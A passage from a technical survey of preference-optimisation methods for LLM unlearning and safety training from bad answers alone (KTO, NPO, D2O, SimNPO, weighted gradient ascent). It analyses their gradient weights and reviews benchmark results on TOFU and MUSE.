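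Implementations differ in how they compute the reference point z₀. *Aligning Diffusion Language Models via Unpaired Preference Optimization* (Jindal, Sang and colleagues, 2025) adapts KTO to a model that fills in masked tokens in parallel instead of writing from left to right. It uses the batch's average log-ratio as the reference point, with no clamp. In training on both desirable and undesirable examples, this reference point raised the model's win rate over the original model by 5 to 9 percentage points compared with having none. On a batch of only bad answers, the same code would subtract the average fall in log-ratio from each answer's own fall. Answers that fell together would keep their full gradient weight however far they had fallen, and the loss would stay at half of λ_U, so the loss curve would look flat while the model deteriorated. It is worth checking how an existing KTO program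 computes z₀ before using it on negative examples alone.

### A gradient that fades in both directions

With z₀ at zero, the gradient weight of the undesirable half is

$$\lambda_U\,\beta\,\sigma(\beta r)\left[1 - \sigma(\beta r)\right]$$

KTO's gradient weight peaks at r = 0, where it equals λ_U β/4. At β = 0.1 and λ_U = 1 that is 0.025, whereas NPO's weight starts at 1. AdamW largely cancels this constant factor when the loss is used alone. But if a developer replaces NPO with KTO and keeps the same retain loss, the retain loss counts 40 times as much relative to the loss on bad answers. Setting λ_U to 4/β restores the balance at the start of training.

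The table shows how the weights change with r at β = 0.1. The KTO column gives the weight as a fraction of its starting value.

| Log-ratio r (nats) | Gradient ascent | NPO | KTO, z₀ = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| +50 | 1 | 1.99 | 0.027 |
| +20 | 1 | 1.76 | 0.42 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| −20 | 1 | 0.24 | 0.42 |
| −50 | 1 | 0.013 | 0.027 |
| −100 | 1 | 0.00009 | 0.00018 |

If W is NPO's weight, the KTO column is W(2 − W). For answers that have become less likely, the two losses behave much alike, though KTO's weight fades a little later. It reaches one half at r = −17.6, compared with −11 for NPO. Repeating the earlier calculation for a single example, with λ_U = 4/β so that both losses start with the same push, gives

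$$s + \frac{\sinh(\beta s)}{\beta} = 2t$$

for the total fall s after training time t. At β = 0.1 and t = 1,000, the answer has fallen by about 60 nats, against 53 under NPO. KTO therefore slows the divergence about as well as NPO does, and like NPO it never brings it to a complete stop.

As an answer becomes much more likely than under the reference model, its gradient weight nearly doubles under NPO but falls almost to zero under KTO. Under the same assumptions, bringing an answer from r = +50 to zero takes 30 units of training time with NPO, 50 with gradient ascent and 396 with KTO.

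How often this matters depends on the reference model. If the reference is a copy of the starting policy, every bad answer, even one the model gives most of the time, starts at r = 0 and gets KTO's full weight. Large positive values of r arise if the retain loss makes a bad answer more likely, or if the reference is a different model. Suppose a developer fine-tunes a model, finds that it has learned harmful answers, and then tries to remove them using the original model as the reference. The answers that fine-tuning made much more likely have the highest log-ratios, and KTO barely acts on them. A smaller β helps a great deal. At β = 0.01, an answer at r = +50 keeps 94% of the maximum weight.

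### Mislabelled answers

Ethayarajh and colleagues see an advantage in this behaviour. Human feedback contains many errors, and an example that strongly contradicts its label may have the wrong label, in which case KTO avoids fitting the error. They acknowledge that the model may also fail to learn from difficult examples that matter, and they suggest a lower beta and more epochs as a remedy.

In a negative-only run that starts from the reference model, this protection is weak, because a good answer with the wrong label also starts at r = 0 and gets the same full push as a bad one. Nechnech, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Function-Level Execution Feedback for Code Preference Optimization*, found that wrong failure labels hurt training with a KTO-type loss. They used KTO to train code models on whole programs and also on the individual functions within them, which they labelled by running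 unit tests. When they replaced the tests with another language model's judgments, the judge agreed with the tests on 94.1% of failing functions but only 52.2% of passing ones. It therefore marked almost half of the correct functions as failures, and training on its labels gave worse results. Some of the harm may come from having fewer good examples, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of pushing down correct code.

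A label that is accurate for a whole answer can be wrong for part of it. Nechnech and colleagues took failing programs that contained both passing and failing functions and replaced only the failing functions with correct versions, which repaired 74.9% of the programs. Replacing the same number of passing functions repaired 1.2%. KTO and NPO both apply their loss to a whole program, so they lower the log-probability of its passing functions along with the failing ones.

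### Does the sigmoid shape help?

Ethayarajh and colleagues tested the shape of the loss directly, though they used both desirable and undesirable examples. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model on UltraFeedback, a preference dataset with AI-generated ratings, replacing KTO's sigmoid with other functions. A log-sigmoid gives the loss on undesirable examples the same shape as NPO's, shifted by z₀, while a linear function gives it a constant slope, as in gradient ascent. They measured accuracy on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks, and GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

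| Function | Push on a bad answer | BIG-Bench Hard (%) | GSM8K (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No KTO training | none | 46.3 | 39.0 |
| Sigmoid (KTO) | fades in both directions | 52.6 | 53.5 |
| Log-sigmoid | fades only as r falls | 43.2 | 42.5 |
| Straight line | constant | 6.1 | 42.0 |

The collapse with the linear function fits what is known about gradient ascent, and it happened even though half the data consisted of good answers. The gap between the sigmoid and the log-sigmoid is harder to interpret because changing the function also changed the loss on good answers, which may explain the gap. These benchmarks also measure general ability, not whether the model stopped giving the bad answers.

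In the same experiments, fixing z₀ at zero lowered the score by 3.6 points on BIG-Bench Hard and 4.0 on GSM8K. A negative-only run probably ends up with z₀ = 0 anyway, so it may lose some of KTO's usual advantage.

### How few good answers are enough?

The best-known evidence that KTO can work with mostly undesirable examples comes from an experiment on Llama-7B. Ethayarajh and colleagues discarded increasing fractions of the desirable answers and kept all the undesirable ones. With 90% of the desirable answers gone, the model still outperformed one trained with DPO on all the pairs, as judged by GPT-4.

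That is a ratio of one good answer to ten bad ones, which is a long way from none. The experimenters also compensated for the imbalance by setting λ_D to 13.33 and λ_U to 1. The good answers made up 9% of the examples but carried 57% of the total weight. This follows their general rule for choosing the weights, where n_D and n_U are the numbers of desirable and undesirable examples:

$$1 \le \frac{\lambda_D\,n_D}{\lambda_U\,n_U} \le \frac{3}{2}$$

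With no desirable examples, the ratio is zero whatever the weights, so a negative-only run cannot satisfy the rule. Ethayarajh and colleagues allow an exception for tasks such as preventing toxic output, where they think giving undesirable examples more total weight may work better. They ran KTO on desirable examples alone and got results similar to ordinary fine-tuning when beta was small, but they report no run on undesirable examples alone.

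Jindal and colleagues repeated the imbalance experiment in both directions on their 8-billion-parameter model, adjusting the loss weights so that good and bad answers counted equally in total. Removing good answers reduced the win rate much more than removing bad ones. Bad answers therefore seem less valuable than good ones when the aim is better answers overall. This has little bearing on a developer who only wants to stop certain answers, but it is a reason not to expect the rest of the model's behaviour to improve.

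### The KTO runs on TOFU

Zhang and colleagues included a method they call KTO among their baselines on TOFU, with and without a retain loss, and used only the forget answers as negative examples. But their loss is not the sigmoid above. They describe it as a slightly different version, and it has the form

$$L = \frac{2}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{forget}}\left[-\log\sigma(z_{\text{ref}} - \beta r)\right]$$

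with β = 0.1. Its gradient weight is 2σ(βr − z_ref), so it does not fade for answers with high log-ratios, and with z_ref = 0 it is exactly NPO. The reference point z_ref is β times an estimate of the KL divergence. To estimate it, Zhang and colleagues paired the forget questions with "I don't know" answers and averaged the log-ratios.

KTO failed when the model had to forget 5% of the authors, both with and without the retain loss, as only the NPO-based methods exceeded a forget quality of 0.05. It failed again at 10%. Zhang and colleagues extended the benchmark to 20% and 30%, where only NPO with a retain loss passed. Some baselines also passed at 1%, but that is the weakest test. Zhang and colleagues plot KTO's scores without listing them. They plot each method at the epoch where its forget quality was highest, so overtraining does not explain KTO's failure.

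Since the two losses differ only in the reference point, z_ref, it is the most likely cause unless NPO used a different beta. Zhang and colleagues do not state whether it did. An estimate of z_ref based on "I don't know" could be too high or too low. If unlearning raises the log-ratio of that reply to +20, z_ref becomes 2, and a forget answer at r = −20 has a weight of 0.036 instead of NPO's 0.24, so forgetting stalls early. If the reply's log-ratio falls to −20 along with the forget answer's, and z_ref is not clamped, the weight stays at 1 and the method behaves like gradient ascent. The TOFU results are therefore evidence against measuring bad answers relative to a stock reply, but KTO's own sigmoid remains untested on the benchmark.

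## Distributional dispreference optimization: contrasting bad answers with the model's own

NPO and negative-only KTO lower the probability of bad answers without specifying which answers should become more likely. Duan and colleagues expected this to cause collapse when the goal is a safe model that still gives useful replies. Their method, distributional dispreference optimization (D2O), compares each bad answer with several answers, called *anchors*, that the model itself wrote to the same prompt. The average over the anchors replaces the human-preferred answer in DPO, so people label only the bad answers.

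### The loss

For a prompt x with bad answer y_l and anchors y₁ to y_K, the loss is

$$L_{\text{D2O}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\left(\frac{\beta}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K}\log\frac{\pi(y_i|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}-}(y_i|x)} - \alpha\log\frac{\pi(y_l|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}+}(y_l|x)}\right)\right]$$

- K is the number of anchors per prompt.
- β multiplies the log-ratios of the anchors, and α multiplies that of the bad answer. DPO uses β for both.
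- π_ref− is the reference model for the anchors, ideally a relatively harmful one such as the model before safety training.
- π_ref+ is the reference model for the bad answer, ideally one with more helpful than harmful content, such as the policy from the previous epoch.
- The sampling policy writes the anchors. It does not appear in the formula and can differ from both reference models. Duan and colleagues describe it as a mixture of the policy at different stages of training.

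If r̄ is the mean log-ratio of the anchors and r_l is the log-ratio of the bad answer, the loss is −log σ(βr̄ − αr_l). When the policy starts as a copy of both reference models, the initial loss is log 2, about 0.69, for any K, α and β. Fixing r̄ at zero would turn D2O into NPO, apart from NPO's factor of 2/β. The mean r̄ resembles KTO's reference point, but KTO treats that point as a constant, while D2O trains the policy to raise r̄.

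### The gradient

Let u = βr̄ − αr_l. The derivative of −log σ(u) with respect to u is −σ(−u), so the chain rule gives

$$\nabla L_{\text{D2O}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\sigma(\alpha r_l - \beta\bar{r})\left(\frac{\beta}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K}\nabla\log\pi(y_i|x) - \alpha\nabla\log\pi(y_l|x)\right)\right]$$

A gradient descent step pushes the anchors' probabilities up and the bad answer's probability down. The same factor, σ(αr_l − βr̄), scales both pushes. It starts at 0.5 and shrinks as the bad answer falls further below the anchors. With α = β and K = 11, the push on each anchor is one eleventh as strong as the push on the bad answer.

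The factor depends on every answer to the prompt, so a program needs all twelve log-ratios before it can compute any gradient. If memory is short, it can compute the factor in a forward pass without gradients and then backpropagate through the answers one at a time, which requires a second forward pass.

### The procedure and its cost

Duan and colleagues ran D2O mainly on Alpaca-7B, a version of LLaMA-7B trained to follow instructions. They took 14,016 prompts, each with one bad answer, from PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset in which people marked answers as safe or unsafe.

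1. Sample the anchors. They wrote 11 safety instructions, asking for example for a reply suitable for children or one in the tone of a caring friend. Alpaca answered the prompts with these instructions placed in front of the question, producing 154,176 anchors. That is exactly 11 per prompt, which suggests one for each instruction.
2. Remove the instructions. The policy sees only the bare question during training and testing.
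3. Warm up with 200 updates on the anchors from step 1.
4. Continue training, and occasionally let the current policy write new answers. Two of these replace existing anchors for each bad answer. The gap between resamplings doubles each time.

Every update used K = 11 and α = β = 0.1, with α and β chosen by a grid search over 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5. The original Alpaca served as both reference models, because using two different ones would have meant loading three models. A developer can also leave out the safety instructions in step 1, and the anchors are then the model's ordinary answers, including its harmful ones.

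This run tested D2O with a nearly fixed set of anchors, because there was very little resampling. One epoch with a batch size of 32 prompts is 438 updates, and the warm-up took almost half of them. Resampling at steps 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on after the warm-up happens eight times before the epoch ends. According to the first version of the paper, the new answers replace anchors in the current batch, which would mean 512 replacements among 154,176 anchors. Duan and colleagues generated most anchors beforehand because sampling during training was slow, and they report only a slight benefit from resampling.

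Sampling the anchors adds the most computation. With a limit of 512 tokens per answer, they could amount to 79 million generated tokens. Training also takes more computation, since each prompt involves twelve answers instead of DPO's two or NPO's one. Duan and colleagues list the added computation first among the method's limitations. Training itself took about an hour and a half on eight A100 processors.

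### What the anchors pull the policy towards

The source of the anchors determines what D2O teaches. Let q be the distribution that the anchors come from. With a single reference model, their expected log-ratio is

$$\mathbb{E}_{q}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)}\right] = \mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}) - \mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,\pi)$$

The first term on the right does not depend on the policy, so raising the anchors' log-ratio brings the policy closer to q. In the published run, q is mostly Alpaca's behaviour when told to be harmless, so D2O trains the policy to behave that way without being told. The bad answers are the only human-labelled data, but the safety instructions also contain human guidance about what a good answer looks like.

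If the frozen reference model generates the anchors without instructions, q is the reference model. The first term is then zero, and the anchors pull the policy back towards its original behaviour.

Anchors freshly sampled from the current policy, again without instructions, barely pull the policy toward them, because the average of ∇log π(y|x) over the policy's own answers is zero. Raising the probability of every answer in proportion to how often the policy already gives it changes nothing once the probabilities are rescaled to sum to one. These anchors affect training mainly through the weight factor, so resampling all of them at every step would remove most of the protection that anchors are supposed to provide.

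### A preference between distributions

The theory behind D2O begins with generation with distributional control, an earlier method that constrains a model's outputs as a whole, for instance by requiring half of them to mention women. Duan and colleagues use a different constraint, which is that people should prefer the policy's distribution of answers to the distribution μ of bad ones. They define the reward of a distribution as the average reward of its answers. Their lemma states that the best policy π* then gives each answer the same reward as in DPO, and gives a distribution π the reward

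$$\phi^*(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)}\right]$$

up to a constant. Putting such rewards into the Bradley–Terry model gives the probability that a person prefers the policy to the bad answers:

$$p(\pi \succ \mu) = \sigma\left(\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}-}(y|x)}\right] - \alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{\mu}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y_l|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}+}(y_l|x)}\right]\right)$$

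According to their theorem, D2O approximately learns this preference. The theorem adds that, when α = β, the preference is an upper bound on the average of DPO's preferences between individual answers:

$$p(\pi \succ \mu) \ge \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\,\mathbb{E}_{y_l\sim\mu}\left[p(y \succ y_l)\right]$$

The proof of the bound moves the average from inside the sigmoid to outside it. Jensen's inequality allows this for a concave function, but the sigmoid is concave only for positive arguments. If, at β = 0.1, one anchor has the same log-ratio as the bad answer and another has one 40 nats lower, the sigmoid's arguments are 0 and −4. The sigmoid of their mean is 0.12, while the mean of their sigmoids is 0.26, so the inequality fails.

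It does hold if every anchor's log-ratio is at least as high as the bad answer's. It also holds if the differences are spread symmetrically around a mean of zero or more, which is plausible once training is working. Even without these conditions, the D2O loss never exceeds the average of the K losses obtained by comparing each anchor with the bad answer separately, because −log σ is convex everywhere.

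An upper bound is a weak guarantee in any case, because raising it need not raise the quantity it bounds. For example, if one anchor is 100 nats above the bad answer and another is 50 nats below it, the preference between distributions is 0.92, but the average preference between individual answers is only 0.50.

The theorem's result is only approximate for several reasons. Eleven anchors represent the policy's whole distribution, and a single bad answer represents μ. The theorem also assumes that the anchors come from the policy in training, but nearly all the anchors used came from the starting model under safety instructions.

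Duan and colleagues also drop constants that their derivation places inside the sigmoid. Such a constant changes the size of each example's gradient but not its direction. A constant of 2, for example, would lower the starting weight factor from 0.5 to 0.12. One of the dropped terms includes the policy's expected reward, which changes during training. Their actual settings avoid this problem because, with one reference model and α = β, DPO's reward formula applies to both anchors and bad answers, and the terms that depend only on the prompt cancel exactly.

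### Is there a two-way KL penalty?

The last part of the theorem is that, when both reference models are the same, D2O implicitly regularises the policy with the Jeffreys divergence, the sum of KL(π‖π_ref) and KL(π_ref‖π). Duan and colleagues argue that KL(π‖π_ref−) should let the policy abandon harmful regions that the reference model covers, while KL(π_ref+‖π) should force it to keep some probability on the reference model's helpful answers.

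The proof doesn't establish this. It derives the anchors' log-ratio from an objective with a penalty on KL(π‖π_ref−), as in DPO, and then states that a penalty on KL(π_ref+‖π) "similarly" leads to a log-ratio for the bad answer. *Beyond Reverse KL* (2023), which extends DPO to other divergences, obtains the log-ratio from KL(π‖π_ref) specifically. For the opposite direction, setting the derivative of the penalised objective to zero gives a reward of

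$$\text{constant} - \alpha\,\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}+}(y|x)}{\pi^*(y|x)}$$

which contains a ratio of probabilities and no logarithm. A loss built from this reward would look different from D2O.

Half of the claim can be argued more directly. If the frozen reference model generates the anchors without safety instructions, their expected log-ratio is exactly −KL(π_ref‖π), so the loss contains that divergence. But the loss depends on the difference between the anchors' log-ratio and the bad answer's, so it can keep falling while the divergence grows.

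### Anchors can fall with the bad answer

Suppose α = β = 0.1, the anchors have a mean log-ratio of −5, and the bad answer has a log-ratio of −30. The weight factor is σ(−3 + 0.5) = 0.076. If the anchors are at −105 and the bad answer is at −130, the factor is σ(−13 + 10.5), again 0.076. The loss is the same in both cases, although the policy in the second case would almost never write its own earlier answers.

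The table compares the factor with its equivalent in NPO, σ(βr), at β = 0.1.

| Anchors' mean log-ratio | Bad answer's log-ratio | Weight factor, D2O | Weight factor, NPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| −5 | −30 | 0.076 | 0.047 |
| −105 | −130 | 0.076 | 0.000002 |
| −100 | −100 | 0.5 | 0.00005 |

NPO's gradient shrinks once the bad answer becomes improbable, regardless of other answers, while D2O's shrinks only when the bad answer becomes less probable relative to the anchors. If the bad answer and the anchors fall together, as in the last row, training continues at full strength, much as it would under KTO with an unclamped reference point. D2O's loss therefore constrains only the difference between them and does not by itself keep the anchors probable.

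The anchors can become less likely even though every step pushes them up, because the same step pushes the bad answer down and the two share weights. Suppose the anchors' average gradient has length 1, the bad answer's has length 1.2, and their cosine similarity is 0.95. With α = β, a small step changes the anchors' mean log-probability in proportion to 1 − 1.14 = −0.14, and the bad answer's in proportion to 1.14 − 1.44 = −0.30. Both fall, but the loss still improves because the bad answer falls faster. Gradients are most likely to overlap this much when the anchors resemble the bad answer, for example when they share its opening or most of its wording.

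Setting β above α gives the anchors some protection. If every log-ratio falls by c nats, the argument of the sigmoid changes by (α − β)c. With α = 0.1 and β = 0.15, a common fall of 100 nats lowers the argument by 5, which raises the loss. But training can still reduce the loss by making the bad answer even less likely, so the anchors may not recover. If α is larger than β, a common fall lowers the loss. A separate loss on the anchors' log-probability would protect them more directly.

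### Harmful anchors

Some anchors will be harmful, since the model that writes them has not had safety training. Duan and colleagues argue that averaging over the anchors weakens the effect of the harmful ones. With eleven anchors, a single harmful one gets one eleventh of the upward push, whereas a harmful preferred answer in DPO gets all of it.

Averaging inside the sigmoid also gives every anchor the same weight, whereas training DPO on the same eleven anchors one at a time would give more weight to those that have fallen further. Suppose the bad answer is at −30, ten harmless anchors are at 0, and one harmful anchor has fallen to −25 because it resembles the bad answer. At β = 0.1, DPO gives the pair with the harmful anchor a weight factor of 0.38 and each of the other pairs 0.047. The harmful anchor therefore receives 44% of the total upward push, just when training had begun to suppress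 it. D2O gives all the anchors a factor of 0.059, so the harmful one's share stays at 9%. The drawback is that a good anchor that has fallen gets no extra push either.

Averaging does not reduce the effect of answers wrongly labeled as bad. Each prompt has only one bad answer, so a mislabeled one still gets the full downward push. A toxicity classifier flagged 47% of the dataset's bad answers as harmful, compared with 41% of all its answers. Either the classifier misses many harmful answers or many of the labels are doubtful. Duan and colleagues acknowledge that they did not study this label noise.

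Averaging over more anchors doesn't help when most of them are harmful, because sampling more from the same source leaves the expected share of harmful ones unchanged. The first version of the paper treats the anchors as a mixture in which a share γ are harmless and the rest resemble the labelled bad answers. If A is the mean log-ratio of the harmless answers and B that of the bad ones, the anchors' expected log-ratio is γA + (1 − γ)B, which differs from B by γ(A − B). The upward push on harmful anchors also cancels part of the downward push on bad answers. With α = β and eight harmful anchors out of eleven, only 27% of the initial downward push remains. If all eleven are harmful, the pushes cancel on average and the policy learns nothing useful. Harmful anchors of a different kind from the labelled answers are worse, because the pushes no longer cancel and training makes the unlabelled harm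 more likely.

In that first version, Duan and colleagues also argued that γ rises during training as the policy improves, and that the D2O loss therefore converges to the loss with genuinely good answers. The revised paper omits this claim, which holds only if the policy keeps replacing its anchors. In the published run, it replaced very few. The share of harmless anchors therefore depended almost entirely on the safety instructions, and without them D2O lost most of its advantage.

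## Choosing the reference model and weighting answers by length or token

At the first step of NPO, every forget answer has a gradient weight of exactly 1 because the policy and the reference model are identical. An answer the model can recite word for word gets the same weight as one it barely knows, because the log-ratio measures how much an answer's probability has changed since training began, not how well the model knew the answer beforehand.

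Fan and colleagues call this *reference-model bias* and attribute two faults to it. NPO gives too much weight to answers that are already close to forgotten and too little to well-memorised ones. It also has no useful weighting early in training, when it behaves much like gradient ascent. On TOFU, with 5% of the authors to forget, they found that most weights were still close to 1 in the first epoch, and that NPO reduced model utility more in the early epochs than their own method did.

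### Equal falls from unequal starting points

A forget set might contain two answers of 100 tokens each. The model has memorised the first, with a mean log-probability of −0.1 per token, and has barely learned the second, at −2. If a model that had never seen either answer would give both −2 per token, ideal unlearning would lower the first answer's total log-probability by 190 nats and leave the second's unchanged.

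In the one-example calculation for NPO at β = 0.1, each answer's log-probability falls by about 53 nats after a training time of 1,000. The memorised answer ends at −0.63 nats per token, so its tokens still have a typical probability of 0.53. The other answer ends at −2.53 nats per token, lower than in a model not trained on it, and longer training barely helps.

Fan and colleagues instead argue that memorised answers stay under-forgotten because their high reference probability makes NPO's weight smaller. But the weight depends only on the log-ratio, which starts at zero for every answer. The equal falls are enough to explain the under-forgetting.

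A better reference model would help. If the reference never trained on the forget set, the memorised answer starts at r = +190 and the other at zero. NPO then pushes the memorised answer with a weight of nearly 2 for most of the way down, and the weight fades only once the answer has passed the reference's level. After the same training time, both answers end about 50 nats below that level. Liu and colleagues used such a reference, and a developer who introduced the unwanted text during fine-tuning may already have one in the checkpoint from before. It suits NPO and not KTO, whose weight is close to zero at r = +190. (D2O also allows a separate reference for the bad answers.)

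### SimNPO drops the reference model

*Simple negative preference optimization* (SimNPO), the method Fan and colleagues propose, replaces the log-ratio with the answer's own log-probability divided by its length |y| in tokens. They took this from SimPO, a version of DPO that needs no reference model. The loss is

$$L_{\text{SimNPO}} = -\frac{2}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{forget}}\left[\log \sigma\left(-\frac{\beta}{|y|}\log \pi(y|x) - \gamma\right)\right]$$

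where γ ≥ 0 is a margin. Writing m for the mean log-probability per token, the loss for one answer is (2/β) log(1 + e^(βm + γ)). Its derivative with respect to m is 2σ(βm + γ), and the gradient of m is the gradient of log π(y|x) divided by |y|. The gradient weight is therefore

$$W_{\text{SimNPO}} = \frac{1}{|y|}\cdot\frac{2e^{\beta m + \gamma}}{1 + e^{\beta m + \gamma}}$$

The table gives this weight at β = 2.5 and γ = 0, before the division by length.

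| Mean log-probability per token | Typical token probability | SimNPO weight × length | NPO weight at the first step |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.1 | 0.90 | 0.88 | 1 |
| −0.5 | 0.61 | 0.45 | 1 |
| −1 | 0.37 | 0.15 | 1 |
| −2 | 0.14 | 0.013 | 1 |
| −5 | 0.007 | 0.0000075 | 1 |

Of the two example answers, the memorised one now gets 65 times the weight of the other from the first step.

With γ = 0, SimNPO in effect compares every answer with an imaginary reference model that gives each token a probability of 1. A positive γ lowers this reference probability to e^(−γ/β), or 0.45 at γ = 2 and β = 2.5, so the push to make an answer less likely fades later. Fan and colleagues recommend γ = 0. In their tests of different γ and β values on TOFU, raising γ at a fixed β lowered model utility, and forget quality fell towards zero when γ was too large or β too small.

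### Dividing by length

An answer's log-probability is a sum over its tokens, so a long answer usually has a larger gradient than a short one. Fan and colleagues calculate that NPO therefore unlearns long answers in fewer steps than short ones, while SimNPO takes the same number of steps regardless of length.

Their calculation describes the early part of a run, and later the bias reverses. Suppose every token of an answer pulls the weights in the same direction, with a gradient of length one, and β = 0.1. After a training time of 0.001, NPO has lowered the log-probability of each token by 0.08 nats in a 100-token answer but only 0.02 in a 20-token answer. After a time of 1, it has lowered it by 0.76 nats per token in the long answer and 2.2 in the short one. Each token in the long answer has moved less, but their total log-probability has fallen so far that the answer's gradient is almost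 zero. Tokens in a real model share only part of their direction, so the reversal would come at a different time, but an NPO run on answers of mixed length can still be biased toward either long or short answers.

On TOFU, NPO's forget quality was 0.58 for the shorter half of the forget answers and 0.81 for the longer half. Both values pass the 0.05 threshold, and forgetting too much also lowers forget quality, so these numbers alone cannot confirm Fan and colleagues' interpretation that NPO under-forgets short answers.

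Dividing by length helps on its own. As β goes to zero, SimNPO becomes gradient ascent with each answer's gradient divided by the answer's length. When both were combined with a retain loss, this version had clearly better forget quality than ordinary gradient ascent, though full SimNPO did better still.

### SimNPO against NPO

Fan and colleagues split TOFU's 5% forget set into two halves to control how well the model knew each answer. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-chat on the retain set and the first half only, then applied each unlearning method to both halves. The table gives the results alongside those of the standard benchmark, where the model has trained on the whole forget set.

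| Test | Measure | NPO | SimNPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Split forget set | Forget quality, half seen in training | 0.00 | 0.70 |
| Split forget set | Forget quality, half never seen | 0.47 | 0.70 |
| Split forget set | Model utility | 0.49 | 0.57 |
| Standard, 5% | Forget quality | 0.79 | 0.99 |
| Standard, 5% | Model utility | 0.57 | 0.58 |
| Standard, 10% | Forget quality | 0.29 | 0.45 |
| Standard, 10% | Model utility | 0.55 | 0.62 |

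The split test gives the strongest evidence of reference-model bias, since NPO failed completely on the memorised half. It is also an extreme case, because text the model has never seen rarely makes up half of a real forget set. Oddly, the model scored only 0.01 on the unseen half before unlearning, even though it had never been trained on those answers. Perhaps some knowledge carried over from the memorised half.

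The differences in the standard results are smaller than they look. With 200 questions, a p-value of 0.79 corresponds to a largest gap of about 0.065 between the two distributions of truth ratios, and 0.99 corresponds to about 0.045, a difference of roughly four questions. At 10%, the difference is about three questions out of 400. The gain in utility at 10% matters more, because SimNPO kept the original model's score of 0.62 while NPO fell to 0.55.

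Some of that gain may come from the retain loss. Fan and colleagues searched retain weights from 0.5 to 1.5 for NPO and from 0.05 to 0.25 for SimNPO. SimNPO's forget gradient is much smaller, so even these lower weights can give the retain loss more relative influence than it has in NPO. For a memorised answer of 40 tokens, SimNPO's forget weight starts at 0.88/40 = 0.022, so a retain weight of 0.1 is 4.5 times as large. In NPO with a retain weight of 1, the forget and retain weights start equal.

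Fan and colleagues tested length and memorisation separately by training a small GPT-2 on random sequences over ten states. The retain sequences moved mostly among states 1 to 3, and the two forget groups moved mostly among states 4 to 6 and 7 to 9. They tuned β for each method. When one forget group had sequences of 5 steps and everything else had 20, NPO damaged the retain predictions more than SimNPO did for the same forgetting of the short group. When they left one forget group out of the initial training, the gap between the two forget groups was wider under NPO than under SimNPO.

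Results elsewhere are mixed. On MUSE, a benchmark for forgetting news articles or the Harry Potter books, SimNPO raised the retained knowledge score over NPO's from 23.7 to 48.3 on the books, but only from 37.6 to 39.7 on the news. On a benchmark of hazardous biology questions, the two methods forgot equally well, while accuracy on a general knowledge test fell from 59% to 48% under SimNPO and to 44% under NPO. Zhou, Zytko and colleagues (2025), in *Not All Tokens Are Meant to Be Forgotten*, reran the MUSE comparison with a retain loss. SimNPO again kept far more knowledge than NPO on the books, 52.7 against 10.6. On the news, SimNPO scored −97 on a test of whether an outsider could tell that the model had trained on the forgotten articles, hardly better than the original model's −100.

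### What is lost without a reference

SimNPO saves little computation by dropping the reference model, since NPO needs only one stored number per answer from it. Without that number, SimNPO cannot distinguish answers that training has suppressed from answers that are unlikely because text of that kind is always hard to predict.

A harmful answer in varied prose might have a mean log-probability of −2 per token and still be typical of what the model writes. At β = 2.5, SimNPO gives this answer a weight of 0.013 (before dividing by length), so training barely lowers its probability, whereas NPO starts it at full weight. The problem is worse for safety data than for memorised text, because memorised text has unusually high probabilities. A smaller β reduces the problem, and at β = 0.5 the same answer gets a weight of 0.54.

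SimNPO also does not compare the policy with its starting point, so its weight does not measure how far the policy has drifted. The initial loss is no longer (2/β) log 2, so that value can't be used as a quick check on the code. β also needs retuning because it now multiplies a per-token mean log-probability. Fan and colleagues searched β values from 0.05 to 0.2 for NPO on TOFU, and from 1.5 to 5.5 for SimNPO.

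### Weighting each token by its own probability

SimNPO and NPO both apply one weight to a whole answer. *Rethinking LLM Unlearning Objectives* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) compared unlearning losses by their gradients and concluded that weighting each token separately works better. Its measure, the *G-effect*, is the dot product of the unlearning loss's gradient with the gradient of the ordinary prediction loss on some data. A negative value means an unlearning step raises the prediction loss on that data, which is desirable for the forget set but harmful for other data.

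For gradient ascent on Llama-2-7B, the G-effect on the forget set dropped to about −350,000, and the G-effect on other data followed almost the same curve. The gradient of log p contains a factor of 1/p, which had passed 10¹⁷ by about step 30. NPO's G-effects were much smaller in magnitude. Its weights tended to be larger for answers whose updates did little harm to other data, but some harmful updates also received large weights.

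*Weighted gradient ascent* (WGA) cancels the factor 1/p directly:

$$L_{\text{WGA}} = \mathbb{E}_{\text{forget}}\left[\sum_i p_i^{\alpha}\,\log p_i\right]$$

where p_i is the probability of token i given the tokens before it. At α = 5, the setting for most of the TOFU runs, a token at p = 0.9 has a weight of 0.59 and one at 0.5 has 0.03. As with NPO's weight, the program must treat this one as a constant. Otherwise the gradient changes sign at p = e^(−1/α), and at α = 5 training would raise every token below 0.82.

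Wang and colleagues also applied NPO's weight token by token, using each token's probability under the policy and the reference. The table shows their results for Llama-2-7B trained to forget 5% of the authors, with a KL penalty on retain data. *Extraction strength* is higher when the model can complete the original answer after being prompted with less of it.

| Method | Extraction strength, retain data | Extraction strength, forget set | Model utility | Forget quality |
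|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 0.83 | 0.77 | 0.63 | 1 × 10⁻¹⁴ |
| Gradient ascent | 0.03 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 4 × 10⁻⁶ |
| NPO | 0.17 | 0.08 | 0.53 | 5 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Token-wise NPO | 0.50 | 0.02 | 0.63 | 1 × 10⁻¹⁴ |
| WGA | 0.47 | 0.01 | 0.64 | 8 × 10⁻⁸ |

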